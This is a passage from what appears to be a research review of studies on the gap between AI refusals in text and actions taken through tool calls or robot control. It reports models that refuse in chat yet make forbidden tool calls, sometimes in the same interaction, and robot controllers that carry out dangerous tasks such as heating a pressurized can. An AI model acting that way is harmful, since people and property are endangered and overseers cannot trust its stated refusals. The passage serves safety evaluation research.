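The remaining failures were concentrated among requests that would damage the robot or property. The model refused 59.0% and 64.0% of these, respectively, compared with 97.2% of requests that would harm a person. The original model showed a similar pattern in its text responses, refusing 91.7% of requests that would harm a person, 28.2% of those that would damage the robot and 40.0% of those that would damage property. Using placeholder refusals with the larger training set raised the refusal rates for robot and property damage to about 86%.

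More varied training data did not help on this test. The model trained on the full mixture refused 68.9% of the physical-safety requests when the answer called for coordinates, while a version trained without the social-bias examples refused 82.9%. The test also has no harmless versions of these requests, so it can't distinguish better judgment from general caution about robots.

### Refusing in text while calling a tool

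Agents act through tool calls, which are structured commands to search the web, change a record or send a payment. Experiments on language models show a similar gap between what models say and the tool calls they make. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) gave five open models matched requests with and without tools. Of the harmful requests that a model refused in chat, 10% to 52% led to an unsafe tool call. A system prompt that stressed safety reduced the share from 25% to 3% for Gemma 3 27B, but only from 63% to 39% for Qwen3-14B. The requests with tools also named specific tools, so the two versions differed in wording as well as in the type of output.

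*Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues, 2026) measured the effects of some of these changes separately. Across eight open models, refusal rates were 15.5 to 84.4 percentage points lower when the models were instructed to act with tools than in ordinary conversation. A system prompt that only described the model as an agent made little difference. Showing the models the tools while still asking for an answer in prose accounted for 35% to 88% of the drop. The study counted a call to the relevant tool as compliance, so the models were calling tools even though the request asked for prose.

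The models still represented harm when they had tools, since a direction in their activations that separated harmful from harmless requests in conversation also separated them fairly well with tools. But for requests at the same position along that direction, the models were less likely to refuse when they had tools. This resembles Wei and colleagues' account of VLMs that recognize harm without refusing. Rodríguez and colleagues could not establish which stage of training causes the drop in refusals.

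A refusal and a forbidden action can even occur in the same interaction. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) tested six commercial and open models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. With a prompt that stressed safety, they found 219 such cases in about 4,500 interactions. With a prompt that encouraged tool use, 79.3% of GPT-5.2's refusals came with a forbidden call, compared with 7.2% of Claude's. Cartagena and Teixeira scored only the final text, so a model could have called the tool, seen the result and then refused. Claude did better largely because it avoided tools. Among interactions with at least one call, all six models were unsafe at similar rates.

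Training a model on written refusals sometimes reduces its harmful tool calls. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Before Retrieval Begins*, trained seven open models on 80 written refusals and 80 ordinary answers, with no tool calls in the data. In three models, the share of harmful requests that led to a web-retrieval call fell by 20, 55 and 62 percentage points, and the models still made nearly all of their harmless calls. The other four models lost some or all of their normal tool use. Each model had only one training run.

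Those three successes conflict with the words-only result for coordinates. Nawal and colleagues did not train the models to use tools at the same time, whereas Qwen3-VL was also being trained on location tasks. Those tasks may have taught Qwen3-VL to comply, although the models and requests also differed.

### Robots that act on the answer

*Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (Sun, Leet et al., 2026) tested seven recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on five unsafe tasks for a two-armed robot. The models refused 73% of requests for written instructions, but only 18% to 25% when controlling a simulated robot, depending on the type of command. GPT-5.6 Sol refused every written request but did not refuse in any of its trials on a physical robot.

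The robot setting alone doesn't explain the drop, because models that had to write a plan for the robot refused 84% of the time. A lack of information about the objects doesn't explain it either. For three of the tasks, models given a list of the objects refused most requests for a written plan, but never refused when they had the same list and controlled the robot.

Many of the failures came before any decision about refusing, because some models misidentified an object and others named it without considering the danger. In 174 runs, models complied with a request to put a pressurized can on a burner without mentioning pressure, fire or an explosion. The same models described these hazards when asked in text. The gap was reversed on one task, stabbing a doll. Both Claude models complied every time a user asked in writing for instructions, but robot control produced more refusals on this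 task than on any other. There were only five tasks, each with one wording, so a different selection could change the overall percentages considerably.

Vision-language-action models, which output robot movements directly, are usually trained on demonstrations of completed tasks, which contain no refusals. *HazardArena* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) paired unsafe tasks with safe ones that require the same movements, so that a model too unskilled to complete an unsafe task would not be counted as cautious. As four such models got better at the safe tasks, they also completed more of the unsafe ones.

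Chen and colleagues then added movements that serve as refusals. The robot approaches the work area and returns to its starting position without doing anything dangerous. But when the safe and unsafe versions of a task looked or sounded alike, the trained models relied on superficial cues.
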